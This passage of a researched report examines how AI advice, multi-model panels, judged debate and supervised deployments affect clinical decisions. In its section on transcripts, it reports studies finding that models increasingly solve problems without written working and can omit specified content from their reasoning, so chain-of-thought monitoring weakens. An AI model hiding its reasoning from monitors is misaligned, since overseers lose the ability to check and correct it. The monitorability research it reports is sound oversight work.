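Citations made the physicians more willing to change their minds, whether or not they should have. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. This may be partly because people judge sources more generously when they already find the answer convincing. Even so, linking claims to evidence will not protect a doctor who sees a relevant-looking source and doesn't check whether it supports the claim.

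Other studies also found that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants' diagnoses less accurate than they were without help. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

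The harm looks much smaller in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, but this is a share of all observations, including those where the AI was right. Counted the same way, the physicians in Chanda's study made 3% of their answers worse, although they gave up a right answer about a third of the time when CORA wrongly contradicted it. A hospital needs the overall rate to know how much harm occurs now, and the rate when the AI is wrong to estimate how much to expect if the model gets worse.

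People can also trust a model too little. Across ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people and AI disagreed on about a third of cases. The AI was right in most of these, but when it was, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Results were better when one person and the AI answered separately and, if they disagreed, a second person with no earlier answer to defend broke the tie. A hospital would have to pay for a second opinion on about a third of its cases, though it could limit this to decisions where a mistake would be serious.

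### Unanimous and divided panels

A panel can influence people more strongly than a single model because its members appear to confirm one another. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with crowd workers, who each made 50 predictions about income, reoffending or speed dating. After each first answer, they saw the predictions and explanations of one, three or five AI advisers and could revise it. Each adviser was right exactly 70% of the time.

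In two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one. Five advisers brought no further gain. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when the majority contradicted their first answer:

| Task | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel divided | Adopted the panel's right answer, panel unanimous | Adopted the panel's right answer, panel divided |
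|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but also much less likely to correct a wrong one. Among people who initially disagreed with the panel, final accuracy was slightly higher when the panel was unanimous (53 to 57%) than when one member dissented (47 to 51%). Dissent therefore made people rely less on the panel without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

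The researchers did not assign unanimity at random. It depended on the case, and a case that misleads all three advisers may also be harder for a person. A stricter test would show everyone the same case and majority answer, but hide the dissenting opinion from half of them. The participants were also not clinicians, and doctors may find it easier to judge a dissenter's argument in their own field.

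Still, a developer shouldn't hide dissent to make advice more persuasive. People need reasons that help them decide who is right. A doctor can do little with "one of three models disagreed," but knows what to check if the message adds "because the kidney test is eight months old." With five advisers, people improved when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. It's probably better to treat a nearly even split as a sign that the panel has no reliable answer.

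### How much there is to review

Someone who can't read every answer may ask the panel to flag the doubtful ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and the panel flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The person then reads 135 flagged answers, of which 40 are wrong and 95 are right. The other 10 wrong answers are among the 865 that the person doesn't read.

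This is quite useful. About 30% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers and 1.2% of the unflagged ones. But if wrong answers become rarer and the panel's flagging rates stay the same, the workload hardly falls:

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
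| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
| 1 | 101 | about 1 | 0.8% | 0.2 on average |

If each review takes ten minutes, finding a mistake takes about 34 minutes when 50 answers are wrong and more than two hours when 10 are. A reviewer who finds that 13 of every 14 flagged answers are right may well stop reading the flags carefully. With only 10 mistakes, the panel would have to flag fewer than 1% of right answers for half of the flagged answers to be wrong.

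Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correct 80% of the flagged wrong answers but make 5% of the flagged right ones wrong, roughly the rate at which physicians in Chanda's study did so. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong before review, the reviewers correct 32 and introduce about 5 new errors, which leaves 23. If only 5 are wrong, they correct about 3 and introduce 5, which leaves 7. Below about 8 mistakes per 1,000 answers, this review would add more errors than it removes.

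The panel's flagging rates will probably change as well. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for the panel to notice, especially if its members make the same ones. A hospital therefore has to measure these rates again whenever it changes the model, which means checking some unflagged answers.

### Judged debate

Flagging shows a person where to look but doesn't help with a question the person can't answer. Judged debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, is meant to help with such questions. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

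*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains how a developer could use such debates in training. The developer rewards the models according to the judge's verdicts, so they learn to argue in whatever way wins. This encourages honesty only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Irving and colleagues tested the idea on image classification. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that what the debaters revealed in that test made a judge with limited information more accurate.

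Early tests with human judges gave mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that debate helped in one study when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In another study, models debated computer code before judges who couldn't program, and the results were mostly negative. Judges may need a minimum level of ability before debate helps them.

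Two newer experiments are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. In both kinds of session, judges could question the models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

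However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. In this experiment, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of sessions, well above the score for debate. The two methods would do equally well if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when the adviser might be misleading people on purpose.

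*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known technologies. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing again would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points on average, and their final score was not far above chance.

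Combining several judges' votes helped more. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before reading it. Discussion among human judges after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This fits the evidence from medical diagnosis that much of a group's advantage comes from collecting separate opinions.

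Models can't simply replace the human judge. Debate improved GPT-5.2's judgments from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and those of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these experiments tested doctors with real patients, so it would be premature to add judged debate as a step between a panel and a treatment decision.

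### Supervision in real clinics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic in 2025. Patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched by video, ready to interrupt. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the doctor at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

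The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but three times they spoke to patients about something in the conversation, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. A hundred conversations without a stop is reassuring but can't rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. Having a physician watch every conversation is also too expensive for ordinary use.

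In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, the doctors who saw the patients said they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. A written warning from a panel could also go unread.

Reviewing AMIE's work afterwards takes less time than watching it live. In a study with actors playing patients, Vedadi and colleagues estimate that review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. The reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The review format was new to them, and some edits served other purposes, such as adding advice about when to seek urgent care. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that human approval makes an answer safer.

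A person could also step in before the panel reaches a verdict. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* simulated conversations between doctor and patient agents. Correct interventions at vulnerable points raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, and wrong or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. In a real case, the person would not know in advance whether their intervention was correct.

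Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles by having clinicians make the decisions and a model called AI Consult look for mistakes. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had earlier used decision trees to give reminders for common conditions, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw. It introduced its first version based on a language model in February 2024 and audited 100 randomly selected cases before developing it further. In the later study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, independent physicians judged that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

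This is stronger evidence for daily practice than answers to written cases, because the clinicians were treating real patients. But it concerns a single model, so it doesn't show that a panel would do better. Fewer errors on paper also don't show that more patients recovered. The arrangement suits accountability well, since the clinician has to form a plan before the model can criticise it.

### What a transcript can show

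A transcript records what the models wrote to each other, which may differ from how they reached their answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this gap is growing. That report and the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), conclude that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

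One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over very long texts.

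In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better base models and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps. They conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

If a model can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, its short explanation of a medical answer may leave out the considerations that settled it, though these tests don't show that medical panels hide their reasons. Tumor board minutes can also be incomplete, since a surgeon's stated reason may not be the whole reason. But a surgeon who is asked about it later may remember the case, while a model asked the next day will write a new explanation, which may have little to do with how it reached its original answer.

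A transcript is still good evidence of which facts a model cited, who objected and what the person could have read. A developer can test whether a cited fact mattered by running the case several times with it and several times without it. Suppose a panel in the prostate cancer case recommends surveillance in 9 of 10 runs with the earlier radiation dose in the file, and in 3 of 10 without it. The dose then influenced the answer. If the panel recommends surveillance equally often either way, the dose probably wasn't decisive, even if a model cited it as the reason.

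### Records to compare with outcomes

To learn whether a panel's verdicts are any good, a hospital has to compare them with what happened to the patients. Much of the necessary information is impossible to recover later, so the program has to save it at the time:

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact file each model received | Separating a bad judgment from a missing fact |
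| Model versions, instructions and search tools | Noticing when an update changes the results |
| Each model's first and final answers, with objections | Checking whether discussion helped and how often dissenters were right |
| The person's own opinion before seeing the verdict | Counting the right answers that advice spoiled and the wrong ones it corrected |
| What the person opened and when | Telling a rejected warning from an unread one |
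| The final decision and the reason for any departure from the verdict | Comparing advice that people followed with advice they overruled |
| The outcome on a date fixed in advance | Scoring the panel and the person by the same standard |

The Boston study shows why several of these entries matter. Halfway through, the researchers replaced AMIE's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a single accuracy figure covers two versions. To check outcomes, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks after each appointment. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases and had put it first in 55.

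Even this check was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the doctor who made it had often read AMIE's suggestions first. Suppose AMIE suggested a mild infection, the doctor agreed, and the patient got better without tests. AMIE's answer would count as correct even if the illness had a different cause. A log should therefore include how each outcome was established, so that analysts can look at test-confirmed cases separately.

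Treatment decisions are harder to score because nobody sees how the other option would have turned out. Doctors may also overrule a panel or a tumor board mainly when the patient is frail, so analysts would have to compare patients with similar illness and fitness. This comparison takes many cases. If doctors overrule the panel for 3% of patients, 1,000 patients provide only 30 overruled recommendations, so most hospitals would need to pool their records with others that use the same panel.
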